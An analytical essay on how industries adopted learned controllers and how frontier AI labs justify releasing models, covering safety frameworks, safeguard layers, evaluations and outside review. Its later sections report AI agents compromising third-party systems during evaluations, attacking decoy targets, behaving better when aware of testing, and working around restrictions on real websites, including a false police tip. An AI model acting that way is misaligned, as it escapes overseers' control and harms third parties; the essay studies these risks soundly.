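A network might find the runway in a camera image and outline it on the pilot's display. If its developers classed a wrong outline as a major failure and followed the new standard to level C, an outsider could check which airports, weather and lighting they claim it covers, whether their data include those conditions, and whether the network met its threshold on images not used in training. The outsider could also confirm that the version in the aircraft is the one the developers tested. After an accident, investigators would know what the developers had assumed.

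The certificate would not establish that the network gives a wrong outline less than once in 100,000 hours unless the tests included about 300,000 representative hours with no wrong outlines. It also would not establish how the network behaves on a runway under fresh snow if the stated operating domain excludes snow.

The severity class could go out of date too. A wrong outline is classed as a major failure, rather than a worse one, on the assumption that the pilots will look out of the window and notice it. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much. After a few thousand correct outlines, a crew might stop checking, and the same error could then cause the aircraft to land beside the runway, even though neither the software nor its certificate had changed.

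## Where industry adopted learned controllers

Airliner makers need regulatory approval for their control software, but oil refinery owners generally don't, even though refineries contain hot, flammable liquid under pressure and a control failure can kill people. Refineries and chemical plants therefore help show whether certification rules were the main obstacle to learned controllers. If they were, learned controllers should have spread quickly in these plants.

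### Two surveys of control practice

The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), the field's worldwide body, has twice asked members of its industry committee how much difference various control methods have made in practice. The first questionnaire, IFAC's *Survey-Apr2015* (2015), went to a pilot version of the committee, and Tariq Samad published the results in 2017. *The Industry-Academia split in Control Systems* (Thapliyal, 2019) reports that only 23 members answered, most of them from industry. They ranked PID control, the standard industrial method, first, and *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans several actions ahead and replans at every step, second. Adaptive and robust control ranked near the bottom.

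IFAC repeated the survey in March 2018, and 66 of the committee's 77 members answered (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020, *Industry Engagement with Control Research*). The table gives the percentage who thought each method had a high impact and the percentage who thought it had little or none, along with their forecasts. Some of the figures come from *IFAC Industry Committee*, Samad's 2018 presentation to IFAC's council.

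| Method | High impact now | High impact expected | Low or none now | Low or none expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 91% | 78% | 0% | 6% |
| Model predictive | 62% | 85% | 11% | 2% |
| Robust | 26% | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Intelligent | 24% | 59% | 38% | 11% |
| Adaptive | 18% | 44% | 38% | 17% |

Robust control uses a fixed controller designed to tolerate a stated amount of error in the model. "Intelligent control" usually covers fuzzy logic and neural networks, so it is the closest category to learned control. The sources disagree on whether the forecasts were for 2023 or 2028: IFAC (2019) describes the question as looking five years ahead, but Samad and colleagues quote it as asking about ten.

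The answers also varied by industry. Four of the 14 members with a background in aerospace thought adaptive control had a high impact, compared with three of the 34 from the process industries, such as refining and chemicals. One would expect the opposite if certification were the only obstacle. But the numbers are small, and aerospace includes guided bombs and unmanned aircraft as well as airliners.

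### Model predictive control before its stability theory

Model predictive control is a useful comparison because it spread through a dangerous industry without a stability proof. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports that engineers at Shell first used their version in 1973. In 1976 Richalet and colleagues described another version, which ran a refinery column, a steam generator and a PVC plant. They put the benefit at $150,000 a year for the refinery column alone. By 1999 vendors had reported 4,542 applications with linear models and 93 with nonlinear ones. About two-thirds of those that the vendors classified by industry were in refining.

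Most of these controllers used models fitted to data. Engineers moved each valve or set point (the value a control loop tries to hold) 8 to 15 times over 5 to 15 days, watching the plant around the clock, and fitted a linear model to the responses. A number in such a model, unlike a weight in a neural network, has a plain meaning, such as how far a temperature has risen ten minutes after someone opens a steam valve by one per cent.

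The older LQG theory guaranteed stability if the model was perfect, because it optimized over an infinite time horizon. Process engineers mostly ignored it because it could not handle limits on valves and temperatures, and many either had never studied it or thought it impractical. MPC handled the limits but optimized over a finite horizon, which removed the guarantee.

A plant like the one in Narendra and Parthasarathy's runaway simulation shows what can go wrong. Its next output is u(k) + 1.1u(k−1), where u is the controller's action. Suppose that the target is zero and that the controller looks only one step ahead, choosing u(k) to minimise

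(u(k) + 1.1u(k−1))² + q·u(k)².

Here q is a penalty on large actions. The best action is u(k) = −1.1u(k−1)/(1 + q). With q = 0 the output is exactly zero, but the action grows by 10 per cent at every step. Even with a perfect model, the loop is stable only if q is greater than 0.1.

Theorists published versions of MPC with guaranteed stability in the 1990s, about 20 years after Shell's first application. Qin and Badgwell found that no commercial product made full use of these results. Engineers relied on simulation instead, although it could not cover every combination of limits that a plant might reach. Only one vendor, Honeywell, let them enter the model's likely error and have the software choose safe settings. Industrial users did not regard stability as a serious problem. They wanted to know when a model was good enough to stop testing the plant, and how to find the cause when a controller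 performed badly.

### Why refineries did not wait for a proof

Control engineers therefore do not always demand a proof first. The refineries had good reasons to accept MPC without one. In a typical plant, the MPC software runs about once a minute and sends set points to PID controllers, which adjust the valves every second. If someone switches off the MPC, the PID controllers hold their last set points. The early models could also represent only plants that settle by themselves, so engineers were not relying on MPC to stabilize an unstable plant. Two of the leading products turned themselves off if a critical measurement failed.

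Refineries can also correct mistakes cheaply. Samad and colleagues point out that engineers build each process controller for one plant and can stay on site to adjust it. A carmaker may sell 100,000 copies of the same controller and have to recall them all if the design is wrong, so the carmaker has much more reason to validate it in advance.

Rules do affect the adoption of new controllers in other industries. Samad and colleagues say that airliners still fly with PID loops whose gains follow a preset schedule, at least partly because certification takes so long. Pharmaceutical manufacturers used to have to get a process recertified if they changed its control system. Craig, Aldrich and colleagues wrote in 2011 that this had held back progress until the US Food and Drug Administration changed its approach. They report extensive growth in the industry's use of feedback control, from a low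 starting point. That fits the view that rules had slowed adoption, although most of the growth was in conventional control.

But rules do not explain why refineries avoided adaptive MPC, which updates its own model as it runs. Qin and Badgwell found only two such products on the market, despite a strong commercial incentive, and attributed this to the difficulty of adaptive control in the real world. Self-tuning PID controllers had sold very well, though. A PID controller has only three settings, and many of these products tune them only when an engineer asks. An MPC model may contain thousands of numbers, and if a disturbance corrupted some of them, engineers might not notice for days. Engineers who had no certification authority to satisfy were still cautious about online learning, and more cautious where more could go wrong. This supports the view that much of the resistance rested on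 sound reasoning.

Maintenance is another possible explanation. In *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues write that many industries need controllers that are easy to maintain more than they need better algorithms. A plant manager with no view about a learned controller's stability may still turn it down because nobody on the night shift could repair it.

### Neural networks in process plants

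Neural networks entered process control in the 1990s, inside model predictive control (MPC) products. Qin and Badgwell's survey covers two of these products, Aspen Target and Pavilion's Process Perfecter. Their vendors reported a combined 49 applications, about one per cent of the MPC total.

In Process Perfecter, the network was trained on the plant's historical records to predict the value at which each output would settle for a given setting. A simple linear model, fitted to separate tests, described how the output moved to that value. The software also put bounds on the network's estimate of how strongly an output would respond to an input.

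Aspen Target started with a linear model and added a neural network's correction for the plant's nonlinear behaviour. The output of this kind of network flattens out beyond the range of its training data, so the model would wrongly predict that opening a valve further has no effect. The software therefore calculated a "model confidence index" during operation. When the index was poor, it gradually turned the network off and relied on the linear model. This resembles the Simplex idea of falling back on something simpler, except that Aspen Target changed the model and kept the same controller.

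In both products, the network could influence the controller's plan but could not override the fixed limits on how far and how fast each input moved. The vendors supplied the figures and decided for themselves what counted as an application. An application could be a controller for a whole chemical plant or an engine controller that had sold thousands of copies.

Metal producers also used neural networks. Craig and colleagues list neural-network control of water cooling in steel mills among methods that some in the industry considered established.

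### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, announced that neural networks trained on sensor records had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent. The networks recommended settings for equipment such as pumps and chillers, and human operators decided whether to apply them.

Two years later, Google let the software apply the settings itself. According to the companies' account, every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of many combinations of settings, and chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met a list of safety constraints. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators could return to conventional control at any time,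 and the system switched back automatically if it detected a problem.

DeepMind said the savings grew from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months as the networks received more data. It also said it had kept the software within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. The figures are DeepMind's own, for its parent company's buildings. A failure could have overheated servers and interrupted services, but it was unlikely to kill anyone.

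### A distillation column in Japan

The best-documented use of reinforcement learning in a chemical plant is at a Japanese factory now owned by ENEOS Materials. In a field test announced in March 2022, when JSR owned the factory, an algorithm from Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology ran a distillation column for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) said the algorithm could learn to control the plant robustly from a limited number of trials, even with many sensors and valves.

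The algorithm had more direct control than the earlier systems because it operated the valves itself. It had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *Yokogawa, JSR run chemical plant with AI for 35 days* (2022) reports that staff had previously operated these valves by hand because neither PID nor the plant's advanced control could do the job. Staff could therefore return to a familiar method if they had to switch the algorithm off.

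Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system after it controlled the column for almost a year. The companies said it had cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent and eliminated substandard product. The 40 per cent reduction is relative to manual control, so it does not show that reinforcement learning would beat a well-designed MPC system. Yokogawa's later account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, says the system is still in use. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's 2026 coverage, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. All the evidence for this success comes from the companies involved or from trade press reporting what they said.

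Other recent work gives little sign that learned controllers have displaced the older methods. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) compared PID, MPC and a reinforcement-learning controller in simulation. MPC performed best, and PID did well with only three settings to tune. The learned controller handled a change in conditions better than a linear controller would be expected to, but it took several days to tune. *The people behind feedback and machines* (2026) still describes PID as the method used in the overwhelming majority of basic process loops and MPC as the method used to run refineries, but its sources for these claims date from 2001 to 2003, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

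### Set points, slow plants and separate shutdown systems

Most of these learned models worked on slow plants and adjusted set points, while conventional controllers ran the fast inner loops. Other equipment enforced the hard limits. A chemical plant also normally has a separate shutdown system, with its own sensors and valves, and mechanical relief valves that open if the pressure gets too high. These protections don't depend on the learned model being right.

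A learned controller might be allowed to choose a temperature set point between 80 and 90 degrees and change it by at most half a degree a minute. However badly the controller performs, the set point takes at least ten minutes to rise from 85 to 90 and cannot go higher. This gives an operator time to notice, and the shutdown system might act at 100. The argument holds even if nobody understands the controller, but it depends on well-chosen limits, and a separate limit on each set point may not be enough. A column might run safely at its highest feed rate or its highest heating rate but flood with liquid if both are high at once.

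Plants use this arrangement partly out of caution and partly because much of the economic gain comes from adjusting the set points. If a reactor must stay below 100 degrees and its temperature swings by 5 degrees either way, the set point can be no higher than 95. A controller that reduces the swing to 2 degrees allows a set point of 98, which may mean more product from the same equipment. Craig and colleagues write that advanced control usually has to optimise the set points of PID loops to make a significant economic difference.

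The Japanese column is a partial exception because the algorithm moved valves directly. But distillation is slow, and the staff had done the same job by hand.

### Cars as a contrary case

Cars are an exception to this pattern. In the mid-2010s, carmakers began selling driver assistance that used neural networks to find lanes, vehicles and people in camera images, and conventional software to steer and brake. A car can hit something within a second or two of a mistake. A simple switch also cannot enforce the most important limit, the distance to the nearest person, because the car has to perceive the person first.

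The driver was the main backup. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes two seconds to react travels 60 metres before doing anything. In 2016 a Tesla with its driver-assistance system switched on hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US accident investigators cited the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation, as well as the truck driver's failure to give way.

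In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, which disrupted its prediction of her path. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. A refinery would be making a similar mistake if it disconnected its shutdown system to test a new controller.

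Developers accepted learned perception early partly because they had no good alternative, since nobody can write down equations for what a pedestrian looks like. They also needed less permission than an aircraft maker, because US manufacturers certify their own cars. Adoption was quick where approval was not a large obstacle, even though failure could kill, and this is some of the best evidence for the explanation based on rules. However, many of the developers came from computer science and robotics, so their decisions are weaker evidence of what control engineers would have done.

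By early 2026, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars kept some of the older protections, including approved service areas, several kinds of sensor and a separate collision-avoidance system. Most driver assistance on sale still required the driver to supervise, but learned models had taken over more of the driving. Tesla said in 2024 that a single network that turned camera images into driving commands had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets.

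Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. This is good evidence that learned perception can be safe without a stability proof, though it comes from the company. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. About 1.26 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average human driving would lead to less than one death, on average, over 56.7 million miles.

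### What surveys and published successes leave out

The IFAC surveys record the opinions of people who chose to join a committee on industrial control. When the second survey went out, 37 of the committee's 77 members worked in academia and 36 in industry. More than half of those who answered had experience in the process industries, and only ten in the car industry. They rated each method's impact, not how many plants used it. Eleven per cent gave MPC a low rating or none at all, although it had thousands of known applications. Samad and colleagues concluded that control specialists are often unaware of successes outside their own area.

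Samad and colleagues know of manufacturers that use advanced controllers successfully in their products but have not said so publicly, sometimes for reasons of confidentiality. Learned controllers may therefore be more common than the published cases suggest.

Failures are probably even harder to find, because a company has little reason to announce that it tried a learned controller and switched it off. Outsiders may read the same five press releases whether five plants tried one and all succeeded, or fifty tried and only five succeeded.

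The published trials are also short compared with the time between serious accidents. Even if the Japanese column had no serious failure in its 35-day test, the 3/n rule shows only that the failure rate was probably below one in 280 hours. A full year without a serious failure would lower that limit to about one in four months. The plant's other protections can make this uncertainty acceptable, but the trial cannot show that the controller would be safe without them.

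To judge learned controllers, outsiders would need to know how many plants have tried one, how often operators or limits intervened, and why some plants stopped using theirs. The public record for cars is better in one respect, because since 2021 US regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, whether or not the companies want to publish them.

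## How frontier AI labs justify releasing their models

Refineries could let a learned controller choose set points because ordinary control loops and a separate shutdown system limited the harm it could do. AI labs release their models into much less protected settings. The same model might help a student with an essay, run commands on a company's servers and answer a patient's questions about a drug.

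Nobody has proved how frontier AI models will behave on the inputs they may receive, and no outside authority has to approve them before release, as one does for an airliner. But the labs do test them, and with each major model they publish a *system card*, which describes the tests, the safeguards and the remaining concerns. Each lab writes its own argument for releasing a model and decides whether that argument is good enough.

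### Three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a *frontier safety framework*, a policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for models that could sabotage important work, and for models that automate research. It describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold. At the lower weapons threshold, for example, this is a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

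Only the research threshold is quantified in much detail. Anthropic considers it met if AI progress runs at twice its normal rate, probably because AI is doing the research. If the effective computing power behind the models normally grows 9-fold in a year, it grows 81-fold in two, so the threshold is about 81-fold growth in one year.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and rates dangerous models "High" or "Critical" in each. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on capability levels. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a documented safety case before any broad release.

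| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Basis for release | Benefits justify the remaining risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An approved safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal launch review |

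None of these tests sets a numerical threshold like aviation's one in a billion. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of Google's policy, finds that the policy relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

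Some earlier promises were firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Three of those revisions changed or reworded a capability threshold.

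Anthropic defends revising its acceptance criterion by arguing that fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid, because nobody knew in advance which controls would matter. That is plausible for a technology changing this fast. But a company that can rewrite its criterion every few weeks, even with board approval for each change, is in a very different position from an aircraft maker.

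### The model lacks the capability

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it cannot perform dangerous tasks. If it still fails when experts give it good tools and many attempts, whether its safeguards work may not matter much.

Anthropic used a version of this argument when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as "not more capable overall than our most capable general-access model", Claude Fable 5. Anyone who wanted to misuse Opus 5 could therefore already use a model at least as capable overall. Anthropic had also rated the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low and found no new concerning tendencies in Opus 5.

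This reasoning is sensible, but any error in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one. Three weeks later, Anthropic published a report that raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Small differences can also add up over a chain of comparisons. If each new model is 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, and the tests are too coarse to detect the change, the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original.

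The argument that a model falls short of a capability threshold becomes less useful as models improve. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated that model Critical for cybersecurity and High in its other two categories. OpenAI could still argue that the model fell short of Critical in biology, but for cybersecurity it had to rely on safeguards.

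### The safeguards hold

OpenAI first faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It nevertheless concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

The evidence covered several safeguards. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers scanned conversations for misuse. Other monitors checked for unauthorised actions by the model itself. In tests using prompts designed to get around its restrictions on cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

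Suppose the classifiers stop nine in ten of the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. If the two layers fail independently, 8.5 per cent × 0.1 = 0.85 per cent of harmful requests get through. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI can reduce that chance by blocking an account after a few suspicious requests. But the two layers may not fail independently, because a request that gets past the model may also get past the classifiers, much as two programs written by separate teams may fail on the same input.

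OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened these protections. This is some evidence that its framework affects decisions, but OpenAI had another reason for the delay. Its agents had compromised a third party's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards.

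Labs that justify a release by its safeguards also assume that the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Its filters against help with biological weapons had not covered these chats for eleven months. Finding the gap required checking where the filters were running, since no test of how well they work would have revealed it.

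### Tests found no serious misalignment

A model can also cause harm without a malicious user, by pursuing a task in ways nobody authorised. Labs test for this by putting models in situations that create an incentive to misbehave.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI surrounded the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved with decoy targets to see whether a model that could not solve its task would attack the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol.

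The decoy result shows a large improvement in a fault that had already caused harm, but a score of zero does not prove that the fault is gone. By the 3/n rule, if OpenAI had run 300 such tests, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 10,000 attempts in a million similar tasks.

A further difficulty, with no close parallel in an autopilot, is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among its limitations and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Labs try to get round the problem by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI reported that this reasoning was less informative in Astra than in Sol, and said that labs need other ways to check alignment.

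### Competitors and benefits

A lab that can't show that the remaining risk is small in absolute terms can argue that holding back would make things worse. Anthropic gives this as the main reason for its 2026 rewrite. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

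*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI might change its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from AI depends on how people build it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also argues that AI could bring great benefits in medicine and in reducing poverty.

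The argument from competition is flawed because every lab can use it at once. Suppose five labs each create an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The combined risk is about 4.9 per cent, and if one lab withdraws, it falls only to about 3.9 per cent. Each lab can truthfully say that most of the risk would remain without it, but if all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 4.9 per cent.

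Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision, the company must analyse it in its risk report and get explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. These rules make the reasoning visible, but the people who approve it are still part of the company's own governance.

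### Claude Fable 5.2, from claim to decision

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone may use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

The release depended partly on the claim that the model had not reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

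*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the evidence from the system card. Teams used the model on research tasks, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was.

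Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, agreed but wanted to know what higher number would have changed that conclusion. Leaving that number unspecified is a serious gap in the argument, because the time saved had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5 and readers can't tell whether another doubling would matter. If the evaluators had said beforehand that a feasibility score of 6, for example, would cross the threshold, outsiders could check whether they kept to it.

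Anthropic also rated the risk from misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed, but they disagreed about automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model had not met the research threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. METR's estimate is not directly comparable to the threshold, since Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

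The day after the release, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research. The policy allows a determination based on expectations because it counts progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

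What the determination requires is less clear. The policy requires an outside reviewer to examine a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. On a strict reading, a finding about the company's general progress might not put any existing model in that class.

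Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving deployment decisions. That officer and Amodei make the final decision on whether a risk report is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. The system card included test results from METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but neither had to agree to the release.

### Safety cases

UL 4600 already requires safety cases for self-driving vehicles. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed that AI developers write them too. They divided a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They thought safety cases could help both governments and companies that regulate themselves, but that these needed more work before they could inform major decisions.

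For a chatbot, the scope might be one version of the model, sold through one product for six months. The objective might be that the model does not significantly help an amateur make a weapon. The developer could then argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that the safeguards stop it from sharing that knowledge. These two arguments would need different evidence. A critic can challenge any one of these steps and see what follows if it is wrong, which is much harder to do with a list of test scores.

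Anthropic has come close to writing a safety case for misalignment. After a pilot in 2025, it published its first company-wide risk report in February 2026. The August report is 186 pages long and bases its core argument on eight claims. Anthropic argues, for instance, that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Even if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that other measures would prevent a catastrophe. Claude, the model family being assessed, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes its review.

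These claims support one another, as layers of protection do. If the chance of hidden misalignment is 2 per cent and the other measures fail 40 per cent of the time, the combined risk is 0.8 per cent. If "very unlikely" means 10 per cent rather than 2, the combined risk is 4 per cent. Readers who agree with every phrase may therefore disagree about the risk by a factor of five.

Other labs have published less of this kind of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers capabilities, threats and safeguards, the materials for a safety case, but organises them by topic rather than as an argument. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for internal approval. Google says its Launch Review forum approves new models, so the people who judge the case work for the company that wrote it.

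Another problem is that new models can come out between risk reports. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, but it released Fable 5.2 only ten weeks after Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.2 system card therefore describes alignment risk as a change from the previous assessment, so it again relies on a chain of comparisons.

### Outside examiners and the European Commission

The labs have begun to let outsiders see more. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that the public version left out. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

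In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The comparison with bank examiners is useful, but it makes oversight of the labs look stronger than it is. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices.

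Even so, outside testing can improve a model before release. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests in one of SecureBio's tests of biological misuse. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

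Other evidence is published after the decision to release a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested both models on a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards off. The institute published the results on 1 December, three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, and said in an accompanying blog post that they supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

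The European Commission has legal powers that these evaluators lack. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission had been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers since 2 August. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. These powers give labs a strong reason to keep good records, but labs don't need the Commission's permission before a release.

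### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Fortune and The Business Times reported that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

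Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025. Its tests before release had not prevented this behaviour, and the later incidents occurred partly during evaluations, which are supposed to find such problems safely. Anthropic had assessed what its models would do in a test environment, but had not made sure that the environment was separate from the real world. The X-15 programme made a similar mistake when it did not treat the sparking experiment as part of the flight control system.

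Earlier incidents show how easily a test programme can miss such cases. The office of US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in a review of 141,006 runs and asked whether the company could affirm that there were no others. At a rate of three in 141,006, or about one in 47,000, a lab that examined 5,000 runs before a release would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. The calculation assumes that the runs are alike and that the review found every incident.

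After the October report, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

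### The case for releasing in stages

The labs can answer that such incidents are a reason to release models gradually. No laboratory test reproduces everything that millions of users will ask, so some faults appear only in use. It is better to find these faults while few people have access and the company can still change or withdraw the model. The F-15 engineers reasoned similarly when they limited the speeds, altitudes and loads at which their neural network flew.

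OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. It first gave the model to a limited set of organisations, and gave the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend those functions to more people doing defensive work, who could use them to find and repair flaws. OpenAI also expected its first safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, and planned to adjust them as it learned.

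This is a good argument when the stages are long enough for the lab to learn something from them. Suppose 1,000 users each run 100 tasks in the first stage. If there are no serious failures, the 3/n rule shows that the rate of serious failure is probably below one in 33,000 tasks. If a million users then run 100 tasks a day each, a rate near that limit would mean about 3,000 serious failures a day. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that paying customers and developers would get Astra "in the coming days". A few days may be enough to find common faults, but not rare ones.

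Staged release also requires someone to notice the failures. A crash is obvious, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report that the police had received a false tip. Some harms cannot be undone even after a company finds them, and a small first stage only gives those harms fewer chances to occur.

### What a developer's own report can show

A system card or risk report can establish what a lab claims, which version it tested and what risks it knew about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of such reports but decided he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it did not have to reveal, such as the gap in its biological filters. Published claims also let outsiders see when a lab changes its mind, as Anthropic did when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk.

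Mowshowitz's praise depended on Anthropic not leaving out the worst of what it knew. Readers cannot confirm this from the report alone, since they see only the evidence the company selected. Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who can anonymously report violations of its policy, so hiding something important would be harder than in a document written by a few executives. Each year it also hires outsiders to check its compliance, but they review whether it followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

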